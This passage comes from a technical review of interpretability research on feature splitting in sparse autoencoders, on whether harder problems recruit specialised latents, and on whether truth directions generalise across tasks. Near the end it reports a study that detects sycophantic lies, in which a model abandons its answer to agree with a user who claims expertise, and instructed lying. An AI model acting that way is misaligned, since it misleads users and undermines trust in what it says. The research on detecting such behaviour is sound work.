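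x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

where each D is a set of b directions and each z is a list of b numbers. The simplest versions apply TopK to whole blocks, keeping the k whose lists have the greatest length, ‖z‖. The sparsity rule therefore limits the number of active blocks but not the position within a block. A single block with two directions can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, so there is nothing to gain from a second. The length of z shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which value the feature has.

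Grouping latents into blocks also reduces the number of bits needed to specify which are active. If an SAE has 3,000 latents and 30 are active, listing the active ones takes about 239 bits. If the latents instead form 1,000 blocks of three and 10 blocks are active, the list takes about 78 bits, although the 30 activation values must still be sent. In DINOv3, a vision model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions overall. Even when they allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three.

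Fel and colleagues' clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with neurons that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so does each SAE latent, but a single block covered every orientation. They conclude that the many separate latents come from the SAE and don't reflect separate features in the network.

Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, but Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method and applied it to language models. In Mistral 7B, one of their groups contained all twelve months in calendar order. Their method produced less absorption than SAEs, but in the closest comparison, on GPT-2, its reconstructions were worse. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends BSFs to models that control robots.

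### Why a feature still splits across two blocks

Blocks reduce splitting but don't eliminate it. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (August 2026), Jerpelea and Ananthram tested BSFs on artificial data with 128 known features, 64 of them straight lines and 64 curved shapes. Each sample combined four features. The BSF had 256 blocks of three directions each and could use four blocks at a time, so it had more than enough blocks to give every feature its own.

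On average, the BSF's best block for a feature explained 77 per cent of the variance in that feature's contribution. An SAE of the same size explained 36 per cent, or 65 per cent after the researchers grouped its latents into likely shapes. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 59 per cent, while the BSF's stayed at 77 per cent.

The researchers trained the BSF ten times, changing only the random seed. A single block almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori (doughnut shapes). Results for the other shapes (circles, disks and rolled-up sheets) varied from run to run, but every feature was recovered by a single block in at least one run. When one block explained less than 80 per cent of a feature's variance, two together usually reached that threshold. In the remaining cases, even eight blocks fell short.

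To find out how these splits form, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks during training. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time, and their subspaces became more alike. The subspaces then moved apart until they were nearly at right angles, and each covered part of the feature's variation.

They think both blocks first learn the directions in which the feature varies most. Training then adjusts each block only on the samples where it is active, which strengthens any existing differences between them. Once each block covers something that the other misses, removing either would increase the error, so the split persists. This doesn't fully explain the result. The two blocks would rebuild the feature best if they were active together, but with four features present and only four active blocks allowed, using two for one feature leaves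 too few for the rest.

Using 128 or 512 blocks didn't prevent the splits, and allowing eight active blocks caused every feature to split. A rule called Tournament Top-K helped by stopping two blocks from being active together if their directions overlap too much. If both blocks represent the same feature, only one can be active at a time, so each learns to rebuild the whole feature alone. Once they become similar enough, the block that has won more often always excludes the other when they compete. The rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent.

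The problem occurs in real models as well as in artificial data. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most of the features they tested were spread over several blocks.

### How many features are curves

Researchers have not settled how many of a language model's features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found few they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla and colleagues found more, but mostly by looking at properties they expected to vary continuously, so their results don't show how common multidimensional features are overall.

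Counting the blocks in a BSF wouldn't settle the question, because a block can also combine unrelated features. In the artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight-line features sharing one three-dimensional block. They tried to prevent this by using blocks of different sizes, but training didn't match the blocks to the features. The average of about three dimensions in DINOv3 may therefore partly reflect blocks that combine several simpler features.

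Curves also don't explain splits between discrete topics. A latent for character counts can divide into latents for shorter ranges because there are counts in between, but no intermediate values connect the branches of mathematics that divided the latent for "the". A subspace could contain all the branches, but by the definition that Engels and colleagues use, values that never occur together, such as breeds of dog, count as separate features. Splits of this kind could come from finer features in the model or from the sparsity penalty.

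## Do specialised features appear when problems get harder?

The splits described so far come from changing the dictionary. There is little evidence on whether specialised features also appear when the problems get harder. Two SAE studies compare easy and hard problems directly. In one, some latents became associated with reasoning only when a model trained on hard problems. In the other, a single general latent became more dominant on benchmarks that the researchers ranked as harder. Both studies used only mathematics, so neither could show whether a latent was specific to one domain or shared across many. A literature search found no SAE study that varies domain and difficulty together.

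### Latents recruited by training on hard problems

The best evidence for specialisation comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, which compared copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, after reinforcement learning on easy, medium or hard problems. Problems counted as easy if the original model solved them in all eight attempts, hard if it never solved them, and medium otherwise. The researchers trained the frozen SAE, which had 24,576 latents, on layer 16 of another copy that had learned from all the problems.

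They scored each latent by how strongly it was associated with reasoning words:

score = r × eᵅ − n

Here r is the latent's share of all activity on reasoning words, and n is its share on other words. The evenness, e, is 1 if the latent is equally active on every group of reasoning words and 0 if it is active on only one. The exponent α sets how much evenness matters.

A latent counted as specific to hard training if it met three conditions. Its score had to rise fairly steadily during hard training, with a rank correlation above 0.55 between score and training step. Its gain in score had to be among the largest 0.5 per cent. Under easy and medium training, the correlation had to be below 0.30 and the gain at most half as large. The same rule gave the 35 hard, 5 easy and 4 medium latents mentioned earlier.

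To interpret these latents, the researchers calculated which tokens each one would make more likely if its direction went straight to the model's output. They describe five of the 35 as having a clear meaning. One promoted words such as "implies" and "conclude", another "denote" and "assume", and a third "achievable" and "constructions". The other two concerned strengthening a condition and maximising a quantity. All five would be useful in writing a proof. The researchers considered the other 30 "most likely statistical artifacts". Only one of the easy latents had a clear meaning (it promoted "lemma" and "claim"), and the medium latents they describe were for the phrase "set forth" and a template for questions in Chinese. Five latents against one or two is too small a difference for a firm conclusion.

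The selection rule may also have favoured hard training. It takes the largest 0.5 per cent of 24,576 gains, so each kind of training starts with about 123 candidate latents, however much it changed the model. A latent that rises under both easy and medium training then counts for neither. If easy and medium training have similar effects and hard training has a different one, hard training will have the most latents of its own, even if all three changed the model equally.

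The score is also a poor way to find specialised latents, because it is higher for latents that are active across many kinds of reasoning words. A latent for "implies" is as useful in algebra as in geometry. Unless proof counts as a domain, the five clear latents look more like general reasoning latents that only training on hard problems strengthened.

The specialised latents did not replace general ones either. Many latents, including those for defining variables and drawing conclusions, became more associated with reasoning under every kind of training. These latents strengthened most slowly under hard training, which also weakened more reasoning latents than easy or medium training did.

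Some of this weakening may come from damage to the model. The copy trained on hard problems averaged 31.9 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, barely more than the original model's 30.9 per cent and well below the 38.1 per cent of the copy trained on medium problems. The researchers also trained copies on a single problem each. Those trained on a hard problem scored between 48.0 and 71.4 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 64.0 per cent before training. In one damaging run, the model earned its reward by giving only an answer, and its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Reasoning latents will be less active in a model that has stopped writing out its reasoning.

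Because the dictionary was frozen, all of these changes are recruitment of existing features, not splitting. Testing for splitting would require training a new dictionary on each copy and comparing them. The frozen dictionary could also miss a feature that only the copy trained on hard problems developed, because the dictionary was never trained on that copy's activations.

### One latent's share of the strongest activations

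In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on different benchmarks. The model is trained to write out its reasoning before answering. They ran it both normally and with the reasoning section left empty, so that it went straight to its solution. They trained a separate SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 13 for each mode.

Their easy benchmark was the AMC, an American school competition. The medium one was the AIME, the next stage of that competition, and the hard one was OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad and other demanding problems. For each mode, they chose the 20 latents with the most total activity. They then took the 100 strongest activations across these latents on each benchmark and counted how many came from each latent.

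| Mode and leading latent | AMC | AIME | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning (latent 4416) | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Without written reasoning (latent 10770) | 37% | 83% | 100% |

Latent 4416 was active during trial and error, for example on "Wait, let's see" and in the middle of calculations. Latent 10770 was active mostly on the code that formats mathematical notation. Both could be useful in almost any mathematics problem. As problems got harder, the strongest activations became concentrated in one latent. We might expect them to spread over more latents if harder problems made the model rely on specialists.

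However, this measure is very narrow. Choosing latents by total activity favours those active on many tokens, so a latent for one kind of geometry problem would rarely be among the 20. The measure also ignores all but the 100 strongest activations. Many specialised latents could have become active on the harder benchmarks without changing these percentages.

The sizes of the benchmarks could also produce the trend. Cheng and colleagues used 40 AMC problems, 60 AIME problems and 503 from OlympiadBench. Suppose one latent's activation exceeds 70 on one token in every 1,000, no other latent's does, and each response is 500 tokens long. The 40 AMC responses contain 20,000 tokens, so the leading latent exceeds 70 on about 20 of them, leaving 80 of the 100 places open to other latents. The 503 OlympiadBench responses contain about 250,000 tokens, so it exceeds 70 on about 250 and takes all 100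 places. Its share reaches 100 per cent even though the model behaves the same way on both benchmarks.

If Cheng and colleagues pooled all the tokens from each benchmark, that could explain much of their result. It would also fit their finding that latent 4416 was about equally strong on all three benchmarks (75.2, 72.8 and 73.9). Taking the same number of tokens from each benchmark would remove the problem.

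The order of difficulty is doubtful too. The researchers ranked the benchmarks by the kind of competition they came from, not by how often the model succeeded. Their model was developed from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the reinforcement learning study also tested. In that study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43 per cent of AMC problems, 30 per cent of OlympiadBench and 27 per cent of the 2024 AIME. After training on problems of all difficulties, it solved 59, 39 and 30 per cent. By that measure the AIME is the hardest of the three, although its figures are imprecise because it has only 30 problems a year. If the same order holds for the model that Cheng and colleagues used, the leading latent's share rises from 82 to 100 per cent and then falls to 96 as difficulty increases. Without written reasoning, it rises from 37 to 100 per cent and then falls to 83. The share would still be lowest on the easiest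 benchmark, but it would no longer rise steadily with difficulty.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on its most active latents. They suppressed latents 4416, 8893 and 28634, one at a time, while the model wrote its reasoning. The model then almost never put its final answer in the required box, and its output became much longer and more repetitive. This suggests that some general latents matter a great deal to written reasoning. But the researchers chose these latents for their activity on the easy benchmark and did not compare the effect across levels of difficulty. If specialised latents take over from general ones on harder problems, suppressing the general ones should do less harm on those problems than on easy ones.

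### Expertise latents in written reasoning

Models might also draw on more kinds of expertise when a problem is hard. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It used an SAE with 32,768 latents for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, another model trained to reason in writing. A language model read a short description of each latent and classified 15,436 of them as related to expertise, such as programming terms or financial concepts. That is almost half of the latents, so the label probably covers most of those for subject vocabulary.

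The researchers measured the range of expertise in a piece of reasoning by its coverage, which is the number of expertise latents active at least once, and its entropy, which is how evenly the activity is spread over those latents. When they strengthened a latent for expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", coverage rose by about 391 latents after adjusting for text length. Entropy also rose, and the model's accuracy increased from 27 to 55 per cent.

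The task was a number game in which the model combined a few given numbers to reach a target. It requires arithmetic and some searching, but no knowledge of finance or programming. Hundreds more expertise latents became active anyway, so greater coverage doesn't show that a model is using specialised knowledge. The latents may have responded to the more varied wording of the text, or been only weakly active.

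Kim and colleagues found a link between difficulty and conversational behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, more often asked itself questions, changed perspective and disagreed with itself when a problem was hard. This held whether they measured difficulty by a language model's rating or by how many of four other models failed the problem. However, these behaviours are general ways of reasoning, and the researchers identified them in the text rather than in the SAE. Their main analysis of expertise latents compares different models and different steering strengths. The steering comparison uses responses to the same problem, so difficulty does not vary.

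### Whether harder inputs give sparser activations

If a model relied on a few specialised latents for hard problems, fewer latents might be active. Jin and colleagues found that activations become sparser on harder inputs, but they measured raw coordinates, so their result doesn't directly show whether fewer latents are active. Their study also comes closest to varying both domain and difficulty. They added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from 14 academic disciplines, and in Qwen2.5-3B the activations became sparser with more options in virtually every discipline.

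The extra options also lengthen the prompt, though. Jin and colleagues separately found that longer contexts make the final activations sparser, so the trend across disciplines could partly reflect length. Adding the same amount of text in obviously wrong options would test this.

They explain the trend without specialised features. They trained small models from scratch on artificial facts and rules and tracked the share of squared activation in the largest 5 per cent of coordinates. In the biggest model, it rose from about 27.5 per cent to nearly 32 per cent early in training, then fell back to about 28 per cent while accuracy stayed high. They concluded that a model first concentrates its activity and later spreads it out over inputs it has learned well. On this account, activations on hard inputs are sparse because the model has learned less about them, whereas specialisation would mean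 it had learned something specific to them.

The trend was also weaker in the middle layers and less stable when the model wrote out its reasoning. The two mathematics studies used their SAEs under these conditions, so the finding is little help in predicting how latents would behave in those studies.

### Longer answers

Models usually write more when a problem is hard, which gives every latent more chances to be active. Suppose each of 100 latents is active on one token in 1,000, at random, whatever the problem. About 39 of them would be active at least once in a 500-token answer, and about 99 in a 5,000-token answer. Someone who counted them would conclude that hard problems activate specialised latents, although none of the 100 responds to difficulty or subject.

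Answer length can even reverse a result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) measured the path of a model's activations as it generated an answer. They define directness as the straight-line distance between the start and end of the path divided by the total distance travelled. On a random walk with equal steps, directness is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000, because the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the path. A longer answer therefore tends to look less direct even if the model is doing nothing different.

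The researchers used 500 problems each from programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). Before they adjusted for length, harder problems generally had less direct paths. They then predicted each problem's directness from the logarithm of its answer length and analysed only the difference between the actual and predicted values. This adjustment reversed the overall pattern in all three domains. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and adjusted directness was +0.41 for models trained to reason and −0.04 for similar models without that training. In mathematics, the medians were only +0.05 and −0.11.

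Directness doesn't measure which features are active, so these results don't show specialisation. They do show that studies of latents need to account for answer length. Reporting activity per token helps with the problem that longer answers have more tokens in which features can be active, but not with differences in content, such as more checking and more failed attempts in long answers. Comparing answers of equal length deals with some of this, but it can leave out the hard problems that need long answers. If difficulty affects the model partly by making it write more, adjusting for length also removes some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

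### Topic and success

Harder problems often cover different topics from easier ones. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how difficult AMC questions were for school students. A simple method based only on the words in each question, with rare words given more weight, reached a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with difficulty, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for probes on the models' activations. Since vocabulary alone predicted much of the difficulty, a latent that is active mainly on hard questions might just respond to the words or topics that are common in them.

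The benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues compared also differed in content. With written reasoning, numbers made up 17 per cent of the tokens that activated the leading latents on the AMC but 8 per cent on OlympiadBench. The share of ordinary words rose from 28 to 38 per cent. This may be because harder mathematics is less numerical, or because OlympiadBench contains a different mix of problems. Either way, a change in the active latents could reflect the change in content.

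A latent may also be active mainly on hard problems because it responds to the model's failures. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, give an example in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B responded to a hard algebra problem by repeating the fragment "legitim" until it reached the maximum length. A latent for repeated text would be very active there and inactive on most easy problems, so it would look like a latent for hard algebra.

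Comparing only correct answers could mislead researchers, because the hard problems that a model solves may be the easiest of the hard ones. It would be better to collect many attempts at each problem and compare the correct attempts with the incorrect ones. A latent that is active on hard problems only when the model fails is more likely to reflect the failure than specialised knowledge.

A model's success rate also measures difficulty differently from human judgement. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, Lugoloobi and colleagues could still predict human difficulty well at the highest setting, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation between their predictions and the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. A study that ranks problems by human difficulty may therefore include many problems rated hard that the model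 usually solves.

### Difficulty as a feature in its own right

A model may also have a general feature for difficulty. This feature would be active mostly on hard problems, so researchers could easily mistake it for a specialised one, even though it would be active in many domains.

Lugoloobi and Russell used linear probes to predict problem difficulty from the activations of 60 models. The best probes had rank correlations of 0.88 with human difficulty on AMC problems and 0.81 on programming problems. On school-level word problems, whose difficulty labels were based on how often language models had solved them, the best probe reached only 0.58.

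The direction that the AMC probe found also affected behaviour. Pushing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards the "easy" end improved its accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems. Its answers became shorter and contained more computer code. The model may have improved because it treated problems as easier, or because the direction also encodes a preference for code.

Lugoloobi and Russell trained separate probes on each set of problems, so the mathematics and programming probes could have learned different directions. Their results therefore don't prove that models have one difficulty direction for all subjects. Researchers could check by training a probe on mathematics and testing it on programming, much as they do to see whether a truth direction carries over to new kinds of statement.

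Some of the 35 latents found after hard training might represent difficulty, instead of any particular method for solving hard problems. Lugoloobi and Russell followed the same small model through a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and their probe for human difficulty became more accurate as the model improved. The model's representation of difficulty can therefore change during training, which could make some latents more active.

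### A test that would settle it

A decisive test would use several domains, each with problems at several levels of difficulty. For example, three levels each in mathematics, programming, law and medicine would give twelve groups of problems. All the questions should have the same format, because guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time on questions with four options but almost never on open questions.

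Measuring difficulty by the model's own success rate would give the difficulty levels a similar meaning in every domain. Gjølbye and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for each domain from the results of 32 models, so the same score may not represent the same difficulty in programming and mathematics. Eight attempts per problem would be too few, because a model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight. With fifty attempts, the chance of failing them all falls to 0.5 per cent. Human ratings could serve as a second measure of difficulty.

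The researcher would then take the same number of tokens from each group, from answers of similar length. They should train the SAEs on text from all four domains, since the training text can affect which latents the SAEs find. They should also use several dictionary sizes and random starting points, so that the result doesn't depend on one dictionary.

To measure how specialised a latent is, the researcher could calculate its entropy over the domains:

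H = −Σ q log₂ q

Here q is the share of the latent's activity in each domain, and the sum runs over the four domains. Kim and colleagues used a different entropy, which measures how evenly activity is spread over many latents within one piece of reasoning.

| Latent's activity across the four domains | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.85 bits |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits |

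This measurement needs equal amounts of text from each domain. If mathematics supplied ten times as much text as each other domain, a latent that was equally common everywhere would have a raw score of only 1.15 bits. Scores for rare latents can also mislead, because a latent that is active on only one token always scores zero. The researcher could require a minimum number of activations and compare the scores with those obtained after shuffling the domain labels.

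A fall in the average score on hard problems would not be enough to show that specialised latents had replaced general ones, because the average also falls if specialised latents become more active while general ones stay as active as before. Suppose that on easy problems, general latents scoring 2 bits account for 80 units of activity and specialised latents scoring 0.85 bits account for 20. The average, weighted by activity, is 1.77 bits. If specialised activity rises to 80 units on hard problems and general activity stays at 80, the average falls to about 1.4 bits. It falls to the same value under partial replacement, where general activity drops to 50 units and specialised activity rises to 50. Researchers therefore need to report the two kinds of activity separately.

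Each possible explanation predicts a different combination of results:

| Explanation | General latents on hard problems | Latents that become more active on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists replace general features | Less active, and removing them matters less | Mostly active in one domain |
| Specialists join general features | As active as before, and removing them matters as much | Mostly active in one domain |
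| The model has a general difficulty feature | Other general latents change little | Active in every domain, with scores near 2 bits |

Even a clear drop in general latents could be an artifact of the SAE. A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of active latents on each token, so when specialised latents become active, others must become inactive. Absorption can also make a general latent inactive while the model still uses the general feature. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with different values of L0 and with an SAE that doesn't fix the number of active latents per token. They could also use a probe to check whether the general property is still present in the activations when its latent is inactive.

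Removing latents would show which ones the model relies on. If some latents are specialised for hard medical problems, removing them should hurt performance more on those problems than on hard legal problems or easy medical ones. It should also hurt performance more than removing other, equally active latents. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the damage, because if the model starts at 20 per cent on a group of problems, its accuracy can't fall by more than 20 points. The change in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer would be more sensitive.

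*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives another reason to remove latents as well as count them. The researchers looked for latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples, across many different prompts. They found between 4 and 78, depending on the task and the SAE design. Because the designs differ in sparsity and in how their latents activate, the researchers didn't treat a higher count as better. They checked which latents several tasks shared and how removing latents changed performance.

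All of this would test whether specialists become active, but not whether general latents split. To test for splitting, a researcher would need to train one dictionary on easy problems and another of the same size on hard problems, using the same domains and equal amounts of text. If difficulty causes splitting, one latent in the easy dictionary should correspond to several narrower ones in the hard dictionary. These two dictionaries should also differ more than two easy dictionaries trained from different random starting points.

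Gjølbye and colleagues have published about three terabytes of activations and written reasoning for their programming, mathematics and satisfiability problems, with a difficulty score for each problem. As a first test, researchers could train SAEs on these activations and compare the latents across domains and difficulty levels. All three domains involve formal reasoning, so a fuller test would need new data from subjects such as law and medicine.

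## Does a general truth direction survive harder and more varied statements?

The SAE studies of difficulty didn't settle whether general features weaken on harder problems. Truth is useful for testing this because statements about geography, biology and arithmetic can all be true or false, so a single truth feature would be about as general as a feature can get. Researchers also know in advance which statements are true, so they can look for the feature with a probe instead of an SAE, and the result doesn't depend on the size or sparsity of a dictionary.

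### Measuring a truth direction

A truth probe gives each statement a score:

score = w · (h − μ)

Here h is the model's activation vector on the statement's last token, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is a direction the probe learns from labelled examples. Researchers call w a truth direction.

Researchers usually measure how well the scores separate true from false statements with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) defines AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.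 A value near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements higher than true ones.

Researchers measure how general a truth direction is by training a probe on one task and testing it on another, which they call transfer. They also compare the directions of two probes by their cosine similarity.

### From one city to five

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made both comparisons on tasks of increasing difficulty, measured by the number of steps needed to check a statement.

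The six factual tasks all concerned the locations of cities. The first three used a simple fact, a negated fact, and two facts joined by "and". The other three required counting, for example checking that exactly two of the listed cities are in Germany. The lists had two, five or six cities, and the six-city statements made claims about two countries. Because every factual task draws on the same knowledge, a drop in performance can't come from more obscure facts. Three arithmetic tasks used equations with one, two or three operations.

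The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 25 of 32. A probe trained on simple facts transferred well to negated facts, joined facts and counting over two cities, but did much worse on longer lists of cities. Even a probe trained on the harder task of counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on five-city lists. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

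To find where performance drops, Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on lists of three, four and five cities. Performance dropped at three cities and fell little further at four or five. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting, so the need to count may cause the drop. The same limit appeared in all four models they tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

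### A specialist direction or a lost signal

Poor transfer alone doesn't show that harder statements have their own truth direction. The model's activations might instead contain no clear linear signal for truth on those statements, in which case a probe trained on them would also do badly. Training one probe on the easy task and another on the hard task, then testing both on the hard task, separates the two explanations:

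| Explanation or result | Probe trained on easier task | Probe trained on hard task |
|---|---|---|
| General direction survives | High | High |
| Hard task has a specialist direction | Near 0.5 | High |
| Linear signal is lost | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| Five-city lists | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 | 0.59 with one wording of the prompt |

The five-city result is mixed. A probe trained on two-city lists scores about 1.0 on its own task, so the fall to 0.82 suggests some of the signal is lost. But 0.82 is well above 0.57, so much of the remaining signal lies in a direction the two-city probe doesn't use. The three-step arithmetic result looks more like a lost signal, at least with that prompt.

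A direction specialised for arithmetic should also do badly on other kinds of problem, but the arithmetic probes didn't. When the model was prompted to judge correctness, the two-step arithmetic probe averaged 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks, which was better than it did on slightly harder arithmetic.

A signal could be weak because the model can't do the task. Suppose the model judges each statement correctly with probability q, whether the statement is true or false, and a probe reads these judgements perfectly. A true statement then beats a false one with probability q², and they tie with probability 2q(1 − q), so

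AUROC = q² + q(1 − q) = q

A perfect probe would get an AUROC of 0.82 from a model that is right 82 per cent of the time. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers, so the drop at three cities could reflect miscounting instead of a change in how the models represent truth. Miscounting wouldn't explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.82, because both probes read the same activations.

Statements also get longer as the tasks get harder, and the researchers couldn't rule out that length affected the results. Another confound, task format, fully explained why probes could perfectly separate three kinds of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026).

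### Layers, negation and instructions

Whether a truth direction looks general can depend on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple facts scored almost perfectly on them but near 0 on negated facts, apparently because it had learned something that reverses when a sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated facts.

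Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described this reversal with two directions. One, t_G, separates true from false statements in general, and the other, t_P, reverses under negation. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are then

t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and p, the cosine similarity of t_A and t_N is

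similarity = (g² − p²) / (g² + p²)

A probe for affirmative statements transfers to negated ones when g is larger than p, but ranks them in reverse when p is larger. Vicidomini measured a similarity of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where an affirmative probe scored 0.98 on affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.95 on the negated statements, so the model did represent whether they were true.

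At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10 per cent for the general one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, both explained about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. A researcher who had probed only layer 7 might have concluded that the model had no general truth direction.

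Probes for simple facts worked from early or middle layers, while probes for harder tasks (arithmetic and longer lists) worked only in later ones. Comparing easy and hard statements at one early layer could therefore make the truth signal seem absent from the hard ones when the model just hasn't computed the answer yet.

Poulis and colleagues also asked the model whether each statement was correct. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Transfer from one-step arithmetic to the simple city tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and transfer from two-step arithmetic, which had been weak, rose to 0.96. Putting a meaningless sentence of the same length before the statement also shifted the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer in this way. None of the instructions made probes transfer well to the longer lists.

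Adding other kinds of context can have a similar effect. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that truth directions with and without context were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in middle layers.

### Separate directions for separate tasks

The evidence on more varied statements appears to conflict. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argued that models have many truth directions that can't be reconciled. They trained probes on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They labelled the model's own answers as correct or incorrect. This differs from labelling statements supplied by a researcher, because the model may have no indication that its own answer is wrong.

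In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes for general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics remained separate. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and more similar pairs tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 activation coordinates. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15 per cent of their coordinates. For each task, a probe built by combining the directions of the other six did worse than one trained on the task itself. A design with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them was no better than an ordinary probe trained on the same six tasks.

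The title's "orthogonal" overstates how different the directions are. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Sparse probes are also weak evidence, because when two coordinates carry nearly the same information, a sparsity penalty can make two probes use different ones. The failure to combine the other six directions is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on either measure.

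### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) replied that general and specialised truth directions can coexist in one model. They used five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind did well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world.

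Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed to transfer to two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55 on both. To test the first kind, sycophantic lies, the researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular option. They counted an answer as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. For the second kind, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers then counted true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it often ranked those statements in reverse.

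However, a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues took this as evidence that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on single domains fail to find it.

A probe trained on several domains together can also succeed by adding up specialised directions. Suppose truth varies along direction a in one domain and along a perpendicular direction b in another, and activations in each domain don't vary along the other's direction. A probe with w = a + b will classify both perfectly, although the domains share no truth direction. Azizian and colleagues found signs of this. A probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as one made by adding the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each separate probe on its own task.

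The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, a joint probe works when its training data include the target domain. The difference is that Ying and colleagues also found strong transfer between single domains. Adding up directions can't explain this transfer, because each probe was trained on only one domain. The transfer is good evidence that plain statements share a direction. The evidence for a direction that also covers the two kinds of lie is weaker, because it depends on the joint probe.

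Vicidomini provides some evidence that the direction along which true and false versions of statements differ most works less well on mixed material. On one set of factual statements, this direction scored 0.79, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary probe. On a mixture that included questions about common misconceptions, it scored 0.64 and the probe scored 0.84. The main direction of difference changes with the material, but a probe can still find a direction that works fairly well for all of it.

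### Why perpendicular probes can share a feature

A probe learns whichever direction best separates its training examples, which may not be the direction in which the model represents truth. Suppose truth changes only the first of two coordinates in two tasks, adding 1 for true statements and subtracting 1 for false ones. In the first task, something unrelated, such as sentence length, adds an amount s to both coordinates. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel s. In the second task, something else adds s to the first coordinate and subtracts it from the second, so the best probe adds the two coordinates.

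The two probes have perpendicular directions, (1, −1) and (1, 1), and each does badly on the other's task if s varies a lot. Yet truth has the same direction in both tasks. Probes can therefore have low similarity and transfer poorly even when the tasks share a truth feature.

The opposite can happen as well, since probes with very different directions may give almost the same scores. Ying and colleagues therefore compared two probe directions u and v with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

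similarity = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

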